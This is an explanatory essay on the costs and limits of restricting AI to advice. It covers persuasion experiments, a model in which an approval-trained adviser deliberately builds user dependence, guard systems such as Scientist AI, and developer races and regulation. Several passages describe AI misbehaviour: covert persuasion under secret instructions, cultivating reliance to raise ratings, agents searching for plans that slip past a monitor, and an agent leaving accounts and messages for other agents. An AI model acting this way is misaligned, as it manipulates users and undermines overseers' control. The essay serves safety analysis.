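AI can now out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters who had chosen the policy issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p, compared with a conversation about something else.

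The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and people rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Limiting an adviser's messages may therefore make it both less influential and less useful, as with the low-bandwidth oracle.

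People were also bad at recognising false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, as a share of the total, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. This casts doubt on any argument that people will act on an AI's good advice and reject the rest. But these people were discussing public policy with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and they might have more time and incentive to check claims before a medical or financial decision.

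Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. It had secret instructions to argue against the participant's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers estimate that this covert persuasion would have changed support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

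One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention. Those who did see its arguments shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants with the biased chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

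This is reassuring about a hidden agenda on a subject users rarely raise, but less so about an adviser, because people consult an adviser about the decision it might try to influence. The instructions were also deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study, so a more determined company might have more influence.

### When an adviser can raise its own following rate

Even if each conversation has little effect, people may gradually stop questioning an adviser they use every day. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this by letting the adviser's messages change how often the person follows its advice. A driver who asks for directions may check each turn at first, stop checking because the directions are usually right, and after a year be unable to find the way alone.

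Let r be the following rate. In each round, the person does what the adviser says with probability r and what they would have done anyway with probability 1 − r. The rate in the next round is

(1 − δ) × r + η × (1 − r),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − r means that growth slows as less independence remains. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts by ignoring the adviser follows it 10% of the time after one such message, 18.5% after two, and eventually about 67%.

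Oberman assumes that training rewards the adviser for the user's approval, and that people who rely on it more give the same answer a higher rating. In each round the adviser can either give the most helpful answer or send a message that builds reliance. The second option costs c in approval now but raises the following rate, and each unit of the following rate adds α to approval in every later round. Let γ be the weight the adviser gives to approval in the next round relative to this one. Building reliance pays once γ exceeds

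c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

A patient adviser has a γ close to 1. If γ is below the threshold, the best policy is always to give the helpful answer, and any existing reliance stays constant or fades.

In Oberman's main example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. The threshold is then about 0.91, so an adviser with a γ of 0.95 is patient enough. Suppose, however, that the following rate returns to zero at the end of each session:

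1. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 in approval.
2. It raises the following rate by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to approval in each later round.
3. In a 15-round session, the 14 later rounds are worth about 0.097 after discounting, so the message doesn't pay.
4. In a 16-round session, the 15 later rounds are worth about 0.102, so it does.

The incentive begins at sixteen rounds, but the danger at that point is still tiny. The same equations give the following results for longer sessions.

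| Rounds before reliance returns to zero | Reliance-building messages the adviser sends | Following rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| Never returns to zero | 64 | 47% |

The adviser eventually stops building reliance because each further message gains less. A more patient adviser stops later. With a γ of 0.99 and no resets, the person would come to follow the advice about 90% of the time. In this example the adviser always recommends a worthless activity over a valuable one, so a person who follows it 47% of the time loses 47% of the value they could have had alone.

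A safety test before release would miss this. The rate at which people follow the advice is low at that stage, and no single message can change what a person does by more than the current rate. Every message would therefore pass a test that compares its effect with that rate, even as the rate climbs.

### Safeguards in the model

Two safeguards help in Oberman's model, and both reduce usefulness. One is a cap on how often the person follows the advice, set so that the conversation can't change the cap. For example, a hospital could let doctors see an AI's advice on only one case in ten. The cap limits how much the adviser can take from the person in future, but it also blocks most of the good advice.

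Its guarantee is also weak over a long relationship, because following one message can do permanent damage. If each round is worth at most 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the most a person can secure is 20. A cap of 1% guarantees only that they lose no more than 4 of that 20, and a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. If an adviser recommends a ruinous step in every round and the person follows the advice 5% of the time, they have a 64% chance of taking that step within 20 rounds.

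The other safeguard is a short memory. If the user's reliance returns to zero before the adviser can benefit from it, the adviser has no reason to build it. But someone who has come to trust the system will probably still trust it after its memory is deleted. Oberman accepts that a reset doesn't limit influence if people start each session with a lot of trust. Neither safeguard reverses damage already done.

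Changing the reward can also remove the incentive. The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for one answer at a time, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. The predictor in Bengio and colleagues' design is never rewarded for what people do with its estimates, so it wouldn't gain from people relying on it either. Oberman's result is about advisers trained to win approval over many rounds, and is no reason to think that every adviser would cultivate dependence.

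The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction:

- People can use advice to make a plan of their own. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.
- Reliance doesn't respond to the quality of the advice, so bad advice never costs the adviser any trust.
- The adviser can't change what the person wants, and the person doesn't lose skill through lack of practice. Including either could make the loss worse.
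- There is only one adviser, so the person can't compare it with another.

The numbers in the example are also invented. Some evidence suggests that reliance grows with use, since experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users. In the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 over the four weeks before the covert persuasion began. The change is small, and users may have just learned that the system worked well. Neither result shows that a system built up trust for its own benefit.

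### Does safety cost as much as it saves?

In Oberman's model, an AI adviser is harmless but useless if people never follow its advice, and it becomes an agent that acts through a person if they always do. The benefit and the danger both depend on how often people follow the advice. If they follow good and harmful advice equally often, say half the time, they get half the benefit of letting the AI act and half the risk.

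If people couldn't tell good advice from bad, restricting an AI to giving advice would be a poor compromise, because following only some of its advice would never be the best choice. People would do best to follow all of it if the AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and none of it otherwise.

In the earlier example of a single decision, the person alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. Suppose that people follow disastrous advice as often as any other wrong advice.

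| Right advice followed | Wrong or disastrous advice followed | Share of the AI's advantage gained | Share of the AI's risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 111% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row roughly matches the rates at which radiologists followed GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. At these rates, people would lose no helpfulness and avoid 70% of the risk. The radiologists still did worse than the model, though, because they less often found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The persuasion experiments are closer to the second row, since false claims were about as convincing as true ones.

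An AI that intended harm would probably cause it more often than its honest mistakes suggest, because it could choose when to give harmful advice and how to word it. If the remaining 30% is a risk of catastrophe, the AI may still not be safe enough to use.

The restriction does better against harm that takes many steps. In each of the test runs in Anthropic's four incidents, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. An AI that could only advise would have to get a person to carry out every command, at a person's speed. Testers of Claude Code's permission prompts let through about 86% of harmful steps. Even at that rate, a plan with 20 such steps would succeed only about 5% of the time.

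That calculation assumes that the person judges each step afresh. Someone who has accepted the first five steps may stop checking, and a harmful plan could consist of steps that each look harmless. An adviser that people always obey is still somewhat less dangerous than an agent, because it is slower and gives them more chances to notice a problem, but the delay also makes it less useful.

### Separating usefulness from influence

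Independent checking can separate an AI's usefulness from its influence, because it lets people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A proof that a computer can verify is the extreme case. Checking fails for the kind of plan Yudkowsky worried about, which nobody can evaluate before trying it.

The person checking also needs to be independent. The maintainer in AISI's test had no history of relying on the model and no reason to accept its code. A colleague who used the same AI every day might have been easier to persuade. Elsewhere in the incident, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that human judgement stopped the worst outcomes, but only narrowly in several cases.

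Consulting several advisers can help too. Suppose each of two systems recommends 90% of good actions and 10% of harmful ones, and a person takes an action only when both recommend it. If their recommendations are independent, the person takes 81% of the good actions and 1% of the harmful ones. Compared with following one system, the person takes a tenth fewer good actions and nine-tenths fewer harmful ones.

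The independence is doubtful, however, and if both systems make the same mistakes, the second adds almost no protection. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from other companies behaved somewhat like Mythos 5, though less strongly. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A user who wants independent second opinions would have to choose advisers with different training and prevent them from communicating.

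Delaying decisions may work better than either when there is time. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A sound proof or a good choice of drug to test is still useful after a month, so waiting would reduce the adviser's influence more than its usefulness.

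But people could forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and an adviser that stays available can repeat its arguments. A traveller whose replacement flight leaves in an hour also can't wait. These methods therefore protect people best in the large, slow decisions where an advice-only rule reduces helpfulness least.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An adviser's predictions can also change what happens. Oberman compares his model with performative prediction, studied by Perdomo and colleagues, in which a predictor alters the outcomes used to judge it. The effect grows with the rate at which people follow the advice, so a forecast that is harmless when few people listen may become dangerous when many do.

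Suppose a sound bank can survive withdrawals by up to 30% of its depositors, who all consult the same AI. If the AI forecasts that the bank will fail and 20% would withdraw in response, the bank survives and the forecast is wrong. If 40% would withdraw, the bank fails and the forecast is right, but a forecast that the bank is safe would also have been right.

Once the following rate passes 30%, a reward for accuracy no longer determines which forecast the AI gives. The AI can choose the outcome and still score perfectly, even without access to any accounts. The counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, would forecast that the bank is safe. Several competing forecasters might also help, but only if depositors didn't all switch to the most alarming one.

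### When the user is the danger

The restriction offers least protection against people who want to do harm, because they follow harmful advice willingly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude for purposes including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. An advice-only rule would slow some of these operations, since the attackers would have to run every command themselves. It would do much less to prevent harm from a fraudulent letter, which is dangerous as soon as someone has the text.

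Refusing bad requests is a separate safeguard from limiting an AI to advice, and an adviser often can't tell who is asking. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a colleague unhappy. When the user claimed to be the target and asked what to expect, the model gave a list that a bully could use as easily as a victim, including tactics such as correcting someone publicly over small things.

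Sometimes an AI has to withhold information to help one side without helping the other. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in some games, an AI can give a defender the most help possible without helping an attacker if it reveals part of what it knows, but not if it reveals everything. When they told the model that they couldn't be sure the person asking was sincere, it suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice helps a victim and is of almost no use to a bully, but a victim who wanted to recognise a bully's tactics early would get less help than before.

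## Can the cost be lowered, and would developers accept what remains?

Developers can recover much of the lost helpfulness by letting an AI act within limits instead of restricting it to advice. Most of the gain is time saved, because people no longer have to carry out every step themselves. But this also brings back some of the risk, and a developer that accepts the helpfulness still missing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

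### Between advice and free action

With plan approval, a job that would otherwise need 162 separate approvals needs only one, which the user can give before going to bed. This recovers most of the time lost to waiting and allows jobs with more steps than a person could perform. Users may still turn down a good plan.

The risk returns when events don't go to plan. Suppose a traveller approves an itinerary at nine in the evening and the airline cancels the flight at two in the morning. The AI can wait and lose the replacement seat, or improvise without approval. The plan could include a response to each problem, but ten problems can occur in 1,024 combinations. A simple spending limit would apply to all of them, but the AI would decide everything else.

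Another arrangement lets the AI act freely as long as someone can undo the result. Anthropic's study of agents built on its models found that only 0.8% of their actions appeared irreversible. If people approved only those, a job of 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. But the few irreversible actions may be the valuable ones. US airlines, for example, must hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours only if the booking is made at least a week before departure. So the AI could not count on undoing its purchase of the replacement seat at two in the morning.

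Some actions also look easier to undo than they are. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't recall a copy that the AI sent to a stranger. Even when an action can be undone, somebody has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent makes one error in every 100 actions and its user checks after 5,000, there will be about 50 errors to find, with later work built on top of them.

A third possibility is to have another system check each action and veto the harmful ones. This takes seconds and doesn't require a person to be available, so it recovers nearly all of the lost time. The remaining loss of helpfulness comes from false alarms. If the checking system wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, an agent has only a 37% chance of finishing a 100-action job without a wrongful veto. At 0.1%, the chance is 90%.

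| Arrangement | What it recovers | What users still lose | Risk that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Most waiting, and jobs with many steps | Good plans they reject, and anything urgent the plan didn't foresee | Side effects and improvised steps |
| Freedom for reversible actions | Nearly all approvals | Urgent actions that nobody can undo | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Automatic veto | Nearly all waiting | Safe actions the guard blocks | Harmful actions the guard misses |

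### How Scientist AI learns what is true

An automatic veto is only as reliable as the system that makes it. Companies already use AI models to monitor other models, but a monitor trained in the same way as the agent may share its faults. Scientist AI is the fullest attempt to build a different kind of monitor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer path than the general-purpose agents that leading companies are building. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

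Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, break agency down into the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to make the system very intelligent while limiting its actions and giving it no preferences. The training works roughly as follows:

1. Software labels the training text. Most of it becomes a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. Only measurements, program outputs, proved theorems and the like go in as facts.
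2. The model looks for explanations of why people said what they did. One explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true, and it has to give that a probability.
3. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities fit the recorded data and one another. It never uses what happens after someone acts on a prediction.
4. Users later ask questions in the format reserved for facts, so they get the model's estimate of what is true and not a guess at what a person would say.

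Suppose ten websites call a hotel quiet, and a website is twice as likely to say so if it is true. Starting from even odds, the odds that the hotel is quiet rise to 1,024 to 1 if the websites wrote independently, but only to 2 to 1 if they all copied one press release. An ordinary language model learns mainly to repeat what the websites say, according to Bengio, whereas this training rewards working out why they say it.

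The facts in the training data come mostly from mathematics, computing and science. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that they are there mainly to teach the model the format for stating facts, which it can then use for questions about people and politics. Nobody has shown that this works. If it doesn't, he expects the model to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be safer than false confidence, but an answer of 50% wouldn't help a traveller who asks whether a colleague will mind a late arrival.

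### The predictor as a guard

To decide on an action, the guard asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the action goes ahead and how likely it is otherwise. In the version that Bengio and colleagues analyse, it blocks the action if

log(odds of harm with the action) − log(odds of harm without it) ≥ α,

where people choose the threshold α. At α = 1, the guard blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. It would therefore block an action that raised the probability from 0.1% to 1%, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 20%, which adds 11 times as much risk. A single threshold would be too strict in safe settings and too loose in dangerous ones.

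Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 actions adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, the guard allows them all, but together they could multiply the odds by about 22,000, raising a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say developers have to check or assume that the whole series is safe, because checking each action doesn't guarantee it.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That assumption is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but it leaves out much of the helpfulness cost. A guard that blocks an emergency stop in a car, or a booking for a stranded traveller, causes a loss that the formula omits. Bengio and colleagues accept that where inaction is risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis and the system needs a cautious fallback.

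Their main theorem concerns the predictor itself. Training might by accident produce one that consistently underestimates a certain harm, and so lets a long harmful plan through. They prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. R is expected to be tiny because a harmful plan needs many errors that fit together, and C is expected to be small because training never rewards the plan's success.

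In their example, a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guard misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the chance would instead be 1%. Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system, so researchers can use the theorem to identify what must be true for the guard to be safe, but not to show that it is true.

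The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. This supports the view in *AI Safety* (2026) that Scientist AI should work alongside independent verification and operational controls.

A capable agent is harder to guard against because it may search for plans that get past the guard. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, and the 100 most effective are harmful. A guard that catches 99% of harmful plans still has a 63% chance of missing at least one, and the agent would then choose a harmful plan because it is more effective than any safe one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no guard can withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. He proposes that the predictor estimate its own uncertainty and reject doubtful cases, and that developers train the guard and the agent together.

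### Building an agent from the predictor

When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, his *Introducing LawZero* described the aim as a "completely non-agentic" AI without memory. In the April interview, he said his way of presenting the idea "could have been better", because people are demanding agents and he had talked mostly about a safe oracle. The next stage of his research is an agent built from the same predictor.

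The principle is simple. For each possible action, the system estimates the probability that it will achieve the user's goal and the probability that it will do harm. It then takes the most promising action that is safe enough. For the stranded traveller, the estimates might look like this:

| Action | Chance of arriving by nine | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message and wait | 20% | Almost none |
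| Buy a seat from the airline | 80% | 0.1% |
| Buy a seat from an unknown reseller | 90% | 5% |

If the user accepts at most a 1% chance of harm, the system buys from the airline. This avoids the time lost to waiting and lets the system do tasks that people can't do themselves. The system may also gain some ability it would otherwise lack, because Bengio would train the predictor on records of what other agents did and what happened next. It still couldn't learn by ordinary trial and error.

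Bengio said in April that the same mathematics would make a harmful agent extremely unlikely. But the paper he and his colleagues published in July covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work. The published safety case is therefore weakest for agents, which would recover the most helpfulness.

Critics doubt that predictors can be kept separate from agents. A program that grades chess moves is a predictor, but the same program, unchanged, becomes a chess player once someone always plays the move it grades highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds an objection like Armstrong's, that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building an agent.

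The best defence is that how a system learns still matters. Training on results favours answers that bring those results about, even when users are trying to prevent them. A predictor trained only for accuracy gives the same answer whatever its users intend to do with it, at least if the answer doesn't affect the outcome. This is an advantage while people weigh each answer, but it shrinks once a program searches thousands of actions for the highest score, because the search will tend to find the predictor's mistakes.

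### What it would cost, and when it would arrive

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. It can use the same kinds of network, methods and raw text, and only the training objective and data preparation differ. But a company that wants one to guard its existing agent has to train two models. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this would double the computing cost, which Bengio agreed was "roughly right". In extra computing, that is an alignment tax of 100%.

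The true figure could be lower, because a guard specialises in predicting harm and may need less computing than the agent. But Bengio warns that an agent could outwit a less capable guard, so a company that cut the guard's computing too far would get little protection. A company that uses a second full-scale model as a monitor has already doubled its costs, so replacing that model with a Scientist AI might add very little to them.

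Any loss of ability is harder to estimate. Bengio thinks ability might even increase, because a model that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin replied that companies would presumably be investing in the method if it gave them better models. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

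*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that Scientist AI will always trail AIs that are allowed to explore, since correlations alone can't reveal causes. For example, records might show that travellers who phone an airline get home sooner than those who use its app, but perhaps experienced travellers are more likely to phone. An AI that could randomly assign travellers to phone or use the app would find out whether phoning helps. This is a good argument about questions that nobody has tested, although Scientist AI can still recommend an experiment. If people have already run one, it can learn from their results.

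LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about ten billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to test larger existing models by retraining them, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. The retraining tests have already run into a problem. Bengio said that most freely available models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little retraining on anything, probably because their developers had tuned them to those benchmarks. A lower score would therefore not prove that Scientist AI had made the model less able.

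Timing may be a bigger problem than price. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics think the method could arrive too late to matter because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more, according to LawZero (2026). That could pay for a demonstration, but Bengio estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions.

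Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with the guard. Bengio said the agent might take "more years than months". METR found that the length of task models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years. A guard designed for today's agents may face far more capable ones by the time it is ready.

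### Two developers in a race

A developer might limit its AI to giving advice if its competitors did the same. But if one of them lets its AI act, the others may have to follow or lose customers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies are making AI more agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it.

A simple game shows the problem. Two developers each choose between selling advice and selling an AI that acts. If both sell advice, each earns 5. If only one sells an AI that acts, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. If both do, each earns 7. But each AI that acts carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer 40, an expected loss of 4 apiece. The payoffs below subtract these losses, simply adding the two risks when both AIs act.

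| | B keeps to advice | B lets its AI act |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to advice** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A lets its AI act** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by letting its AI act. The same is true for B, so both let their AIs act and end up with −1 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, to which Bengio compares the choices companies and countries now face.

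The developers can escape this trap without removing all of the helpfulness cost. Letting an AI act brings in 5 more than selling advice, but the added risk carries an expected loss of 4. Suppose a guarded agent with almost no risk earned 2 more than advice. An unrestricted agent would then bring in only 3 more than the guarded one, with the same expected loss of 4, so neither developer would switch to it. Legal liability for letting an AI act would also be enough if it cost a developer more than the net gain of 1.

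This depends on developers taking the risk seriously. If they believed the chance of disaster was 5%, the expected loss would be 2, and the guarded agent would have to earn over 3 more than advice to keep them from switching. Keeping them from switching also gets harder with more competitors. If ten others already run such AIs, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is only 35%. One more AI then adds 3.5 percentage points of risk instead of 10, so its developer expects to lose only 1.4. In an October open letter on the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) quotes a former Anthropic employee who described a similar resignation among colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening.

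If the game repeats, the developers may be able to cooperate. Each could limit its AI to advice as long as the other did, and let its AI act from then on if the other cheated. A developer that cheats gains 1 per round until the other notices, and loses 6 per round after that. If each round matters 90% as much as the one before, the agreement holds as long as the developers can detect cheating within 18 rounds. But it collapses if a short lead is enough to win outright, as Karnofsky assumed in 2011.

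Some customers may also prefer a restricted AI, which would change developers' incentives. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that banks and armed forces, where a rash action could be disastrous, would be natural early users of Scientist AI. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* argues that Microsoft's business customers need AI that people fully control, so the company has commercial as well as safety reasons for restraint.

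Microsoft has since put some of this restraint in writing in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman presents it as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules.

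This is much less restrictive than keeping the AI to advice, because the model can still act on everything its rules allow. Suppose a travel agent program may spend up to $500 without asking, and the last seat costs $520. Splitting the payment in two would get the traveller home, but under a rule like Microsoft's the program has to leave the seat. Users lose out only on jobs where a rule gets in the way. If that happened in 3% of jobs and breaking the rule would have been harmless in two-thirds of them, users would lose 2% of jobs. A competitor whose program split the payment would win those customers, but it might lose them once the program split a payment that somebody had good reason to stop.

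### Is one careful developer enough?

Yudkowsky thinks a harmless AI would not remove the danger even if its developer survived in the market, because somebody else would soon build a harmful one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that safety therefore requires a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could do this. He also denies that an AI could supply a plan that people could check and then use to save the world, so in his view an AI that only gives advice would not be enough.

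Suppose five developers each run an AI that each year has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 92%. If one of the five restricts its AI so that it carries no risk, the chance falls only to 87%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the search for a single decisive act is misguided. Safe AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by speeding up safety research and giving people convincing evidence of the risks. An AI limited to advice could do both. The philosopher and mathematician Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force would alarm them and make the race worse. Critch preferred that many institutions work together to bring the technology under control.

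A good guard would also be useful to more than one developer. If all five used one that removed 90% of their risk, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would fall from 92% to 22%. One developer's restraint couldn't reduce the risk nearly that much, and the guard doesn't require an AI to stop anyone by force. But if a single developer refused to use it, the chance would be 51%. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a passive system can't deal with holdouts by itself, but his conclusion that an AI has to stop them follows only if governments can't.

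### Rules for everyone

A law could keep developers from undercutting one another, and some laws already require a person to make certain decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision. The law still lets software approve treatment, which limits how much of its help is lost. If an insurer approves 90% of requests, people have to review only the other 10%.

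The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. If each person's check takes three minutes, checking 1,000 matches would take 100 hours.

The time that human review takes depends on whether reviewers actually examine each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours. A law that requires only a signature may therefore add very little work, but it may also protect almost nobody.

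Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger of the most capable systems lies in combining high autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence in one AI. He proposes that governments prevent that combination through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, while developers keep building AI tools that lack at least one of the three.

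This would sacrifice much less helpfulness than restricting every AI to advice. A narrow program could still rebook flights on its own overnight, and a highly intelligent general adviser could still propose cures. People would lose AI's help with work that needs all three at once, such as running a whole company. That loss may be small now, but it would grow as AI became able to do more of that work well. The computing limits would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers train equally capable systems with less computing.

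The institute also organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The ban wouldn't require ordinary AI to be passive, so agents such as today's travel and coding programs could stay in use.

National laws do not affect the race between countries, so Bengio proposes a treaty. Its members would agree to build advanced AI only by methods with strong assurances of safety, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. He would start with a group of democracies and later expand it to the whole world. He thinks ten governments sharing power could withstand one bad member better than a single government could withstand its own corruption. Wiblin objected that such a group might still oppress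 everyone outside it, or that one member might seize control. Bengio answered that the agreement would have to be clear about its mission and each country's commitments, and that there was no guarantee it would work.

Countries would also need a way to check that the others were keeping to the treaty. Bengio thinks changes to software or computer chips could make this possible even between the United States and China, though he says too few people are working on it. An advice-only rule could be especially hard to verify. A country could turn an adviser into an agent with a short program like the one Tallinn described, and it is harder for inspectors to tell what a model's answers are used for than to count chips.

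In the letter published by Transformer, Bengio recalls the 1946 American plan to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed because neither side would leave the race first. He had just briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, and he writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his. The game would predict their support for a slowdown, since both developers do better if both hold back. Their support doesn't show that either would hold back alone, and Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time.
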